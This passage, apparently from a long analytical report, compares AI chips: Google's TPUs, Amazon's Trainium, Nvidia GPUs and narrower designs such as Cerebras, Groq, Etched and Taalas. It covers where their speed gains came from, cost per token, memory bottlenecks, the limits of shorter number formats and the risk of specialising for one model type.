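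Nvidia soon narrowed the gap. Its P40, which the comparison excluded because it was not on sale in early 2015, could perform 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the TPU's rate. Measured by peak speed per watt of rated power, the TPU was about 66 times as efficient as the K80 but only 6.5 times as efficient as the P40. Part of the P40's improvement over the K80 came from manufacturing, since it used a 16 nm process, while the K80 and the TPU used 28 nm. Jouppi and colleagues reply that nobody could know how much of its peak speed the P40 would reach under the 7-millisecond limit, and that they could have improved the TPU as well. Still, the well-known figure of 30 to 80 times compares a chip designed for 8-bit matrix arithmetic with two that weren't using it, so it is a poor guide to how far an ASIC can outperform a modern GPU.

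### How GPUs adopted the same ideas

The tensor cores that Nvidia added to its GPUs in 2017 carry out the large matrix instructions described above. In one tick, each of the first tensor cores could multiply two 4×4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and add a third, which takes 64 multiply-accumulates. Nvidia's best 16-bit speed rose from 21 trillion operations per second on the P100 in 2016 to 125 trillion on the V100 in 2017. Dally's lecture classes both chips as 16 nm, so most of this sixfold increase came from specialisation.

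Later tensor cores handled larger matrices and shorter numbers, down to 4 bits in 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that AMD added similar units to its GPUs in 2020 and Intel in 2022. Nvidia has also made its GPUs somewhat less general. Its best chips' speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific computing, peaked with the H100 in 2022. In 2025, AMD's leading GPU was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at this arithmetic.

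In *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Merritt quotes Dally's claim that GPUs can now be "as efficient as dedicated accelerators". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but Dally's figures partly support him. If instructions account for only 11% of a GPU's energy use, an ASIC that eliminated them could save at most 11% that way. ASICs can still save energy in other ways, such as with larger arrays that use each number they fetch more times.

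Like GPUs, ASICs such as Google's TPU are programmable. Google's developers wrote their networks in TensorFlow, a general software framework, and could run the same programs on either chip. The two kinds of chip therefore differ in degree. The first TPU had a single large array with very simple control, while a GPU spreads many small matrix units across processors that can also run other kinds of program.

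That flexibility is useful because networks change. In 2016, nine papers at a leading computer-architecture conference presented hardware for neural networks, and all nine dealt with convolutional networks, the kind best known for recognising images. Jouppi and colleagues point out that these made up about 5% of Google's workload. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek changed how its V3 language model carries out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. Dally cites this as a change that an overspecialised chip could not have kept up with.

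### Dally's thousandfold gain

Dally has also estimated how much each of these methods contributed. Nvidia's K20X of 2012 performed 3.94 trillion operations per second, using 32-bit numbers. The H100 of 2022 performs about 4,000 trillion, using 8-bit numbers and skipping zeros (sparsity). Dally divides this thousandfold gain into four factors. The last column gives each factor's logarithm as a share of the logarithm of the total gain.

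| Source of gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% |

The factors multiply to 1,000, but some are better supported than others. The factor of 12.5 for instructions is close to the 14-fold energy saving calculated above. The factor of 2 for sparsity is correct as a peak rate but applies only to suitably pruned networks.

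Dally's factor of 16 for number formats looks too high. It assumes that arithmetic becomes four times as efficient each time the length of the numbers is halved, from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8. That is true of the energy used in multiplication, but on finished chips the two halvings together raise speed only about fourfold. Dally's list also leaves out power. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the K20X at 235, so the thousandfold gain in speed came partly from using three times as much power. Energy efficiency rose only about 340-fold, and a smaller factor for number formats would account for most of the discrepancy.

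The factor of 2.5 for the manufacturing process depends on how you measure it. Dally said in his 2026 lecture that he used performance per watt. In the same lecture he extended the count to the Blackwell generation, which brought the total gain to 5,000 times in twelve years. Number formats now contribute a factor of 32 and the process a factor of 3. Another factor of 2 comes from selling two large chips joined together as one GPU, which Dally admitted was cheating a little. The process's share of the gain is still 13%.

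### Transistors or design?

Other analyses attribute most of the gain to transistors. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's forecast, for example, attributes it to smaller transistors and additional cores, but the forecast covers only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so it excludes most of what Dally counts.

Del Sozzo and colleagues object to any speed comparison that mixes number formats. They criticise "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, one version of which is that the company's chips became a thousand times faster in eight years. That figure, equivalent to 138% a year, compares the P100's 16-bit speed with the B200's 4-bit speed using sparsity. At 16 bits and without sparsity, the B200 is about 118 times as fast as the P100, a gain of 82% a year, and half of the B200's speed comes from its second chip.

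Applying both methods to the same chips removes most of the disagreement. By Nvidia's specifications, the K20X has 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. Because the H100 is also larger, transistor density rose only about 7.8-fold. The table compares this with the gain in speed under different assumptions. It also compares the V100 with one of the two chips in a B200, using 16-bit tensor-core speeds. These chips are similar in size, and the number of transistors rose from 21 billion to 104 billion.

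| Comparison | Total gain | Gain from process | Share due to process |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X to H100, any format, process measured by energy efficiency | 1,000× | 2.5× | 13% |
| K20X to H100, any format, process measured by density | 1,000× | 7.8× | 30% |
| K20X to H100, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 17× | 7.8× | 72% |
| V100 to half a B200, 16-bit tensor cores | 9× | 4.9× | 73% |

The manufacturing process accounts for 13% of the gain if shorter numbers, tensor cores and sparsity all count as progress and power is the limit, but nearly three-quarters if the number format stays the same and chip area is the limit. In the last row, transistors per chip grew by about 26% a year and operations per transistor by only 9%. The V100 already had tensor cores, so this comparison leaves out the large one-off gain from introducing them.

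Dividing the gain into these shares also wrongly assumes that transistors and design contributed independently. From the K20X to the H100, transistor density rose about three times as much as the process improved energy efficiency, a consequence of the end of Dennard scaling. Nvidia could supply enough power to keep all the extra transistors in use only because each arithmetic operation took less energy. With fewer transistors, it would have had much less room for tensor cores.

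If number formats have almost stopped shrinking, as Epoch AI believes, the last row is the most relevant for judging how the end of Moore's law would affect AI chips. Smaller transistors would then matter much more to the next decade's gains than Dally's 13% suggests.

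## How much better are today's ASICs than GPUs?

On paper, Google's and Amazon's ASICs offer about two to two and a half times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's best GPU. Nvidia's profit margin is large enough to explain that whole gap. In tests with a language model, Google's Ironwood TPU was about as fast as a comparable Nvidia GPU and gave outside buyers up to 50% more output per dollar. Nvidia was still ahead in tests that used 4-bit arithmetic or its largest systems.

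### Performance per dollar on paper

Epoch AI's price-performance figures, which are based on peak speed, also cover individual chips. Below, an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1. The last column excludes Nvidia's profit.

| Chip | Performance per dollar | With Nvidia's chips at cost |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| GB200 | 1.76 | 7.0 |
| GB300 | 2.33 | 9.3 |
| Trainium2 (Amazon) | 4.38 | 4.4 |
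| TPU v6e (Google) | 5.88 | 5.9 |

The middle column mixes two kinds of price. Nvidia sells its chips, so Epoch AI uses what customers pay. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes the ASICs look better, because an outside buyer would probably pay more for them.

Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025 gives a gross margin of 75%, so producing its goods cost a quarter of its revenue. If its AI chips earn the same margin, a GPU that sells for $4 costs $1 to make, and selling it at cost would quadruple its performance per dollar.

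At cost, the GB300 would be 1.6 times as good value as the TPU v6e, whereas at sale prices the TPU is 2.5 times as good. Even with a margin of 70%, the GB300 would score 7.8 and stay ahead. The GB300 is newer than the TPU, but the GB200, which began shipping within a few months of the TPU, would also be slightly ahead at cost. Only the older H100 would still be worse value than the TPU, whose lead over it would shrink from a factor of 5.9 to about 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, Nvidia's margin therefore accounts for 78% of that lead, and design and manufacturing account for the other 22%.

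This calculation understates the TPU's value for money, because the price Google pays still includes its supplier Broadcom's profit, which Epoch AI has to estimate. If Broadcom keeps more than 37% of what Google pays, the TPU v6e would be better value than the GB300 when both are priced at manufacturing cost. If Broadcom keeps half, the TPU would be about 1.3 times as good value as the GB300 and 1.7 times as good as the GB200. So the advantage from design is probably less than a factor of two, and there may be none.

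Google also saved money by giving its chips less memory. Epoch AI's figures imply that Google pays about $4,100 for a TPU v6e, which has 93% of the H100's peak 16-bit speed but only 32 gigabytes of external memory, compared with the H100's 80.

Google has since begun selling TPUs, which allows a rough comparison at sale prices. Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* puts one sale to Anthropic at about 400,000 Ironwood chips for about $10 billion, or about $25,000 each. Google rates Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, at 4.6 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. At that price it would score about 2.4 on Epoch AI's scale, almost the same as the GB300. The $10 billion may cover whole racks, which would make the chips themselves somewhat better value. The GB300's score also relies on fast 4-bit arithmetic, which developers can't always use.

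ASICs can lower costs even for companies that don't use them. According to Longport, SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI cut the total cost of its computing clusters by about 30% just by threatening to buy TPUs. These savings come out of suppliers' profits, so they can't continue year after year as savings from better chips can.

### Training speed

MLPerf, an industry benchmark, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set standard. In the November 2024 round, 6,144 of Google's TPU v5p chips completed the GPT-3 test in 11.8 minutes. That was only about 25 seconds faster than a system with half as many H100s, so each H100 did nearly twice as much work as each TPU. The H100's peak 16-bit speed is also about twice the TPU v5p's, so the two chips trained the model about equally fast relative to their peak speeds. However, MLPerf does not record prices, and both chips are now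 old.

### Running a language model

Most recent comparisons of ASICs and GPUs measure inference (running a trained model). The chip first processes the user's whole input at once (prefill), which mostly takes arithmetic. It then produces the answer one token at a time (decoding), which mostly takes memory access.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* illustrates this with Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB200s can read 576 terabytes per second from memory, so it needs 0.87 milliseconds to read all the weights once. At every decoding step, it must read the weights and each user's KV cache, a stored record of the text so far. The cache takes up about 280 megabytes for an input of 8,000 tokens.

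Epoch AI fitted these calculations to 111 test runs on Nvidia GPUs. In the best fit, the chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory speed, partly because the memory figure also includes the effect of communication delays between chips. Peak arithmetic speed is therefore a poor guide to how many users a chip can serve.

Nvidia's H200 uses exactly the same processor as the H100 but has more and faster memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing, reports that the H200 runs Llama 70B up to 1.9 times as fast. According to the specifications in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, the H200's memory is only 43% faster but 76% larger. The larger memory presumably helps because it can hold more users' caches at once, so the chip serves more people each time it reads the weights.

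### Ironwood against Blackwell

SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, InferenceX, tests many chips on the same models. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) published the benchmark's first TPU results in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. They ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, in 8-bit arithmetic on the Ironwood TPU and on Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs.

| Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
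|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, at a 20-second median response | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens per second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Implied cost of a chip for an hour | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |

The first three rows are SemiAnalysis's results, and the last follows from its figures for speed and tokens per dollar. The costs cover owning and running the chips, and Ironwood's cost is based on the price for an outside buyer.

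Ironwood's advantage was largest at 20 tokens per second per user, where it produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. Most of the gain over the B200 came from lower cost (a factor of 1.43) rather than higher speed (a factor of 1.05). The two chips have almost the same peak 8-bit speed, so this test is little evidence that the ASIC's design makes better use of that peak. The B300 was no faster than the B200 because Nvidia put its extra speed into 4-bit arithmetic.

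Google's internal cost for Ironwood is $1.03 per chip-hour, less than its customers pay. At that cost, Ironwood's lead at this operating point rises to 77% over the B200 and 130% over the B300.

Users had to wait longer for these savings. With 256 requests running at once, Ironwood took an average of 5.4 seconds to produce its first token, compared with 3.8 for the B200 and 2.4 for the B300. At a median response time of around 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper than Ironwood. Across most of the range, Ironwood produced fewer tokens per chip than the GPUs, but its lower price made up for this.

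Nvidia does better when it can use all its hardware. Ironwood has no 4-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia keeps its lead for developers who accept the lower quality of 4 bits. Nvidia's racks of 72 GB300s can also run prefill and decoding on separate chips. Google has done this internally for years, but its software for outside customers could not yet do it well. SemiAnalysis compared a rack that split the two stages with Ironwood chips that handled both, and found the rack about 30% better value at medium response times, though Ironwood was competitive elsewhere.

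SemiAnalysis expects TPUs to catch up within months. It is helping to optimise the software, which is a reason to trust its forecast less than its measurements. But the measurements cover only one model, which Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning for the TPU.

An older TPU did much worse for outside customers. Aigazine's *NVIDIA widens 5x cost advantage* reports that in tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, running Llama 3.3 70B cost $5.13 per million tokens on rented TPU v6e chips, compared with $1.06 on H100s. Epoch AI's scale rates the same TPU as nearly six times as good value as the H100, but in these tests it cost nearly five times as much to use. Rental prices include Google's profit, and the TPU's small memory is a handicap with this model. At 16 bits the weights take up 140 gigabytes, which is more than four TPUs can hold but fits on two H100s. Aigazine's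 account is secondhand and leaves out much of the method, but the difference from Epoch AI's rating is too large to dismiss.

### Capacity for running agents

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for a chip's memory and its communication with other chips as well as its arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* used this index and chip sales data to find that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

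Buying more chips of the same kind would have raised both figures equally, so the remaining factor of about 1.8 must come from differences between newer and older chips. Faster memory probably explains only part of it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and computing power 3.4-fold, a ratio of only 1.2. Larger memories and faster links between chips probably explain the rest.

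Agents need a lot of memory because they work in many steps, and each step builds on all the earlier ones. A chip that has kept the KV cache from earlier steps can reuse it, while one that has run out of room must fetch it from slower memory or compute it again. SemiAnalysis tested this in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) by replaying 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A group of B300s could keep caches for about 43 million tokens, compared with 22 million for the B200s, although the B300 has only 50% more memory. The model's weights take up the same space on both chips, so all the extra memory is free for caches. The B300s had cached 91% of the text they needed in their fastest external memory, compared with 73% for the B200s, even though the B300s were serving about twice as many agents.

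Links between chips may matter even more, because large models divide their work among many chips, which must exchange results for every token. Wing cites a SemiAnalysis measurement in which a B200 processor ran 4.4 times as fast in a 72-GPU rack as in a smaller server.

These improvements have made new GPUs far better than old ones at running agents. In AgentX, the B300 using 4-bit arithmetic delivered 12 times the H100's performance per dollar on Qwen3.5, although Epoch AI's peak figures for the GB300 suggest a gain of only 2.3 times. The measured gaps between ASICs and GPUs of the same generation are all much smaller than 12 times.

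Some of that gain comes from software, which can outweigh the differences between chips. On another model, GLM 5.3, Quilici and colleagues found that AMD's software was so far behind at high speeds that Nvidia's GPUs would have produced cheaper tokens even if AMD's chips had been free. Wing reports that better software made one AMD GPU 19 times as fast. An ASIC with little third-party software has the same disadvantage, which Google is trying to remove by making TPUs work directly with PyTorch, the framework most developers use to write their models.

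Power is scarce at many data centres, so Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) counts how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt while keeping its responses fast enough. Nvidia's Blackwell systems came first, far ahead of the previous generation. But Nvidia tuned the newest systems itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the older H200 and AMD's chip, so the gap may be partly due to tuning. The first results of both AgentX and AA-AgentPerf covered only Nvidia and AMD chips, so they don't show whether ASICs run agents more cheaply.

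### Who uses ASICs?

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, 65% more than in the quarter before. The quarter ended on 2 August (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Together the TPUs had the computing power of 2 million H100s. This was double the previous quarter's total, a faster rise than in the number of chips, because the mix had shifted to more powerful ones. How much cheaper chips help also depends on whether data centres are ready for them. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that the company could ship significantly more chips, but that he worried about whether customers could put them to use on time.

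Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia still supplies over 60% of all AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Nvidia's share of spending is even larger. In Epoch AI's sales data for the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for 5% of spending but 11% of the computing power bought. Epoch AI also found that Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of its TPUs.

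*The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, November 2026) lists Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as TPU customers. Anthropic, the largest, has committed to more than a million chips. It is buying about 400,000 and renting the rest through Google's cloud. Ibarra and colleagues report that Anthropic uses them mainly for training.

ASICs can train frontier models. Google trains Gemini on TPUs, and Peake reports in *AI Chip Architectures* that Anthropic also runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips. So two of the three leading American developers already depend heavily on ASICs. Neither has pulled far ahead of OpenAI, which has relied mostly on Nvidia GPUs, and this suggests that ASICs don't have a very large advantage in training. The evidence is weak, since the companies also differ in budgets and methods.

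### Narrower designs

TPUs and Trainium chips can train and run almost any neural network. Several companies have given up some of that flexibility, or some memory, to make chips that run models faster. Even a chip built only for inference could speed up part of training, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from large numbers of its own attempts, and generating those attempts requires running the model.

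**Cerebras** makes one processor out of an entire silicon wafer. Its third-generation wafer holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM, so data rarely has to leave the silicon. But it has much less memory than a group of GPUs with the same area of silicon, and Kimi K2.6 would need 12 wafers just to hold its weights. Cerebras' systems can train models as well as run them, but the company is best known for inference, and OpenAI is now a customer. In independent tests in 2025, Cerebras ran Llama 4 Maverick at about 2,500 tokens per second for a single user, compared with about 1,000 on Nvidia's Blackwell. This higher speed doesn't show whether each token costs less. Cerebras' systems also draw more power than GPUs when idle, so they need to be kept busy to be efficient.

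**Groq** also relies on SRAM, but puts it on ordinary-sized chips and uses them only for inference. According to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, Groq's processor can move data at 150 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for the B200's external memory. The drawback is again capacity. Groq's first chip held about 230 megabytes, so the weights of Kimi K2.6 would have filled more than 2,000 of them. Peake reports that Nvidia took over Groq's team in a $20 billion deal. Nvidia evidently thought the approach was worth having as an addition to its GPUs.

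OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip with Broadcom to run language models. For at least part of its work, OpenAI gives up the option of buying whichever chip turns out best, but it gets a processor fitted to its own models without paying Nvidia's margin. The chip is past the announcement stage, since Wheatley (2026), in *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips*, quotes Tan as saying that shipments will continue. OpenAI has also published benchmarks in which Jalapeño beats Nvidia's GB300, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*. These are OpenAI's own tests, so it could choose which models and settings to compare.

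**Etched** went further and designed a chip, Sohu, that can run only transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Removing the circuits that other networks need leaves more room for arithmetic. When Etched announced Sohu in 2024, it claimed that a server with eight of the chips would match 160 H100s on Llama 70B. That twentyfold gain per chip is hard to explain, because Nvidia's GPUs have little instruction overhead left to remove and a transformer-only chip still has to fetch its weights from memory. Much of the gain would have to come from serving very large batches, which GPUs can do too.

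**Taalas** has removed even that step by building one model's weights into the chip's wiring. Its first chip, presented in February 2026, can run only Llama 3.1 8B and small adaptations of it. Taalas reported about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user and let the public try the chip through a chatbot. The company acknowledged that storing the weights in as few as 3 bits had made the answers worse. The chip can't be used for training because its weights can't change. Kimi K2.6 has 125 times as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B, so a hard-wired version would need many chips, and its owner would have to replace them to switch to a better model.

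## Can specialisation keep raising performance, or is it a one-time gain?

Specialisation has so far brought a series of one-time gains, and AI chips already have most of the big ones. Designers can still find more, but the remaining gains look smaller or are far from ready, and many depend on better memory or more transistors.

### The accelerator wall

The best-known case that specialisation runs out comes from two engineers at Princeton. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, measured how much of specialised chips' improvement came from design and how much from better transistors. They defined the specialisation gain as a ratio:

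specialisation gain = measured improvement ÷ improvement expected from the transistors alone

To estimate the second quantity, they built a model from the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The model uses a chip's manufacturing process, area or transistor count, clock speed and power limit to predict how much computation its transistors could support, whatever the task. If a new chip is ten times as fast as an old one and its transistors account for a factor of five, the remaining factor of two came from design.

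They applied this to four kinds of chip, including FPGAs, whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture.

| Chips | Improvement in speed | Specialisation gain |
|---|---|---|
| ASICs for mining bitcoin (per mm²) | 510× | 1.7× |
| ASICs for decoding video | up to 64× | below 1 for the fastest |
| GPUs running games | 4–6× in six years | 0.95–1.4× |
| FPGAs running image-recognition networks | 9–24× | up to 6× |

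A gain below 1 means that the newer chips made worse use of their transistors than the oldest one did.

Bitcoin miners are the clearest case because they always compute the same function. Better transistors account for a factor of 307 in their improvement. The big gain from design came earlier, when miners moved from CPUs to ASICs. In a wider comparison, the best ASIC was about 600,000 times as fast per unit of area as a CPU, but only about 600 times as fast as the earliest ASIC. The first ASIC was therefore already about a thousand times as fast as the CPU, and designers had little left to improve after that.

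Neural networks were the exception, with a gain of up to sixfold. Fuchs and Wentzlaff put this down to the field's youth and expected the gain to level off as the field matured. They projected that performance on these networks would improve only another 2.1 to 3.4 times by the end of transistor scaling. This projection is a poor guide to today's AI chips because it covers only FPGAs, uses just four years of data and is based on the assumption that 5 nm would be the last manufacturing process, when later ones have followed.

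Nvidia's GPUs do fit the general pattern, though. Tensor cores raised their 16-bit speed sixfold in a single year, mostly through specialisation. Over the next seven years, from the V100 to one of the two chips in a B200, design contributed less than a twofold gain in 16-bit speed.

AI has one advantage over bitcoin mining, which is that developers can change the calculation as long as the model still gives good answers, as they did when they switched to shorter numbers. A mining chip has to compute exactly the function that the bitcoin system prescribes. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip architects, attributes the stagnation of mining chips to "computational confinement", meaning that a fixed, simple task leaves few ways to improve the hardware.

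### Number formats are close to their floor

Going from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones took three halvings, and each roughly doubled a chip's speed. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1. Even if models could run on single bits, the usual doubling would make chips only about four times faster. Epoch AI thinks there is "little or no room to shrink further".

Developers are still working on making 4-bit training reliable. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reported the first successful 4-bit training of models with billions of weights on trillions of tokens, with accuracy comparable to 8-bit training. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on models with 8 billion and 30 billion weights, using up to a trillion tokens. With the best method, the final training loss, a measure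 of prediction error, was about 1.2% higher than with 16-bit training for the smaller model and 0.8% higher for the larger one.

To get these results, they had to keep the last 15% of each network in 16 bits. When they used 4 bits in every layer, training of the 8-billion-weight model broke down after 300 billion tokens. Some of the weaker methods also looked better than the best one until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests can't show whether a method will work in a long run.

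The evidence for gains from shorter number formats is much weaker below 4 bits. *TernaryLM* (2026) notes that compressing a finished model this far usually ruins it, so researchers train models from the start with weights of only −1, 0 and 1. That takes about 1.6 bits per weight and lets a chip replace multiplications with additions, which could save more energy than the shorter format alone. But the ternary models that *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) reviews have at most 3.9 billion weights, and models with 2 bits or fewer need more training data to reach their best performance. If a 2-bit model trained twice as fast but needed twice as much data, its developer would save no training time. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) estimates that the most cost-effective precision is between 4 and 8 bits across a wide range of computing budgets, and AI chips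 already work in that range.

### When a chip waits for data

Faster arithmetic doesn't help while a chip is waiting for data from memory. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes. To produce one token for each user, a B200 chip has to read all the weights once, which takes 17.5 milliseconds at 8 terabytes per second. It uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per user, so the arithmetic for one user is 140 billion operations. At 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, that takes 0.06 milliseconds.

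If the chip reads and calculates at the same time, the slower of the two determines how long a token takes.

| Users served at once | Reading weights | Arithmetic | Time per token | With arithmetic twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 ms | 0.06 ms | 17.5 ms | 17.5 ms |
| 32 | 17.5 ms | 2 ms | 17.5 ms | 17.5 ms |
| 281 | 17.5 ms | 17.5 ms | 17.5 ms | 17.5 ms |
| 1,000 | 17.5 ms | 62 ms | 62 ms | 31 ms |

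With one user, the chip runs at less than 0.4% of its peak speed. Below about 280 users, doubling its arithmetic speed doesn't produce tokens any faster. Real systems do worse because the chip also has to read each user's KV cache, which users can't share as they do the weights. Using 4-bit numbers produces each token faster but barely changes the 280-user threshold, since it speeds up the reading and the arithmetic by similar amounts.

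The bandwidth of links between chips has fallen even further behind arithmetic than memory bandwidth has. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) found that link bandwidth had risen only 30-fold over 20 years. In recent AI chips, memory bandwidth has at least kept pace with 16-bit arithmetic. By Nvidia's specifications, the H100 and B200 each need about 300 users to reach peak performance. Nvidia kept pace by fitting more and faster memory, and high-bandwidth memory is now the most expensive part of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) cites Nvidia's figure of up to 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for its next-generation Rubin GPU, 2.75 times as much as the B200.

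### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a task helps less and less as the other parts come to take most of the time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, puts this in a formula. If a chip spends a share *p* of its time on work that a new design makes *s* times as fast, the whole task speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If matrix multiplication takes 80% of a task's running time and becomes ten times as fast, the whole task runs 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast matrix multiplication would make the task only five times as fast.

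The same formula applies to 4-bit training. The B200 is about 4.4 times as fast with 4 bits as with 16. But if 15% of the work has to stay in 16 bits, as in the method Agrusa and colleagues recommend, training runs at most 2.9 times as fast overall.

Speeding up one operation can shift the bottleneck to another, as happens in attention, the step that relates tokens to each other. Attention requires many exponentials as well as matrix multiplications, and the chip computes the two in separate units. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) reports that, for one block of this work on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the tensor cores, which multiply the matrices, and the exponential units each need 2,048 clock cycles. Good software runs both at the same time, so doubling the speed of the tensor cores alone would save no time. Better software would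 also add little. In one measurement the tensor cores were idle for only about 77 of 2,125 cycles, so removing all the idle time would raise throughput by less than 4%.

Nvidia responded by doubling the speed of the exponential units in the B300, which also has 1.5 times the B200's peak 4-bit speed. But attention did not become 1.5 times as fast, because the small memory beside the tensor cores had not grown. In one long-text test in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), the B300 was slightly slower than the older GB200. Rubin's exponential units are up to four times faster again at 16 bits. So Amdahl's law doesn't set a fixed ceiling, but designers have to keep improving more parts of the chip to get the same overall gain, and each part needs transistors.

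### ASICs need better transistors too

The slowdown in transistor scaling also affects ASICs, because they are made of the same transistors as GPUs. TSMC manufactures Google's and Amazon's AI chips as well as Nvidia's. Once a chip's design closely fits its task, the main way to make it faster is to add more copies of the same circuits, which is how bitcoin miners improved.

Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, expected specialised chips to suffer much less from the slowdown, since many of them used older, cheaper manufacturing processes. That was reasonable for chips made in small numbers, but it applies poorly to today's AI ASICs, because their buyers want so many of them, and have so little spare electricity, that the newest processes are worth paying for.

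There is a better reason to think the loss would be modest. *Defying Moore*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, extends Amdahl's law to estimate how much faster deep learning gets when a chip moves from a 12 nm process to a 3 nm one. For language models, it assumes that 64% of the time goes on arithmetic, 26% on waiting for memory bandwidth and 10% on delays that neither explains. The arithmetic becomes 14.5 times as fast and the delays shrink by a factor of about 2.6, but memory bandwidth stays the same. The new running time is

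0.64/14.5 + 0.26 + 0.10/2.6 = 0.34

of the old one, a speed-up of 2.9 times. Three generations of Moore's law would traditionally have brought a factor of eight. After the move, the chip spends about three-quarters of its time waiting for memory bandwidth.

This seems to contradict Fuchs and Wentzlaff, who found that transistors mattered far more than design. But most of their chips ran highly parallel tasks that seldom wait for memory, and bitcoin mining hardly uses memory at all. When a chip running an AI model has to wait for memory, better transistors and better arithmetic circuits both help much less.

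The 2.9-fold estimate may be slightly high. When *Defying Moore* used the same model to predict how much faster Nvidia's A100 would be than the V100, the model overestimated the speedup for five of six applications and was right for the sixth. The article also makes the more ambitious claim that a well-designed 12 nm chip could beat the A100 and the H100, which use 7 nm and 5 nm processes. If so, better design could still raise performance a lot, but the claim rests on modelling a proposed chip called Galileo, which would have to be built to confirm the result.

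### Betting on one kind of model

The more closely a chip fits today's models, the more its owner loses if models change. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that research ideas have sometimes won a "hardware lottery", succeeding because they suited the available hardware and software rather than because they were better than their rivals.

Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. Several companies and governments built specialised AI computers in that decade, but mostly for programs that reasoned with logical rules, which proved to be the wrong approach. Neural networks became popular only after researchers started running them on GPUs, which were designed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year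 later, another team did the same job with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

The same thing could now be happening to some rival of today's networks. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because some of their steps are not matrix multiplications. She admits that nobody can know whether such an idea would have succeeded on other hardware, and capsule networks may just not be very good.

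By Hooker's figures, a new chip takes two to three years to design and pays off only if people use it for more than three years after that. A team that starts at the end of 2026 therefore has to predict what models will look like from about 2029 to 2032. Some teams work faster. *Defying Moore* gives a typical time of about 18 months from detailed design to a working chip, and Google took 15 months to develop its first TPU. Even at that pace, a team has to predict what models will look like over the next four or five years.

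How risky this is depends on what the chip is designed for. Matrix multiplication has been central to neural networks for decades, so a chip designed only for that is fairly safe. The transformer dates from 2017 and is still dominant, so a bet on it nine years ago would have been right too, but its parts have changed a good deal. The smaller model that Agrusa and colleagues trained has 24 Mamba layers and only four attention layers. Mamba layers keep a fixed-size running summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing each new token with all of them. Etched describes its Sohu chip as able to run only standard transformers. Such a chip presumably couldn't run the Mamba layers, which make up almost half of that network's layers.

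### When is a new chip worth designing?

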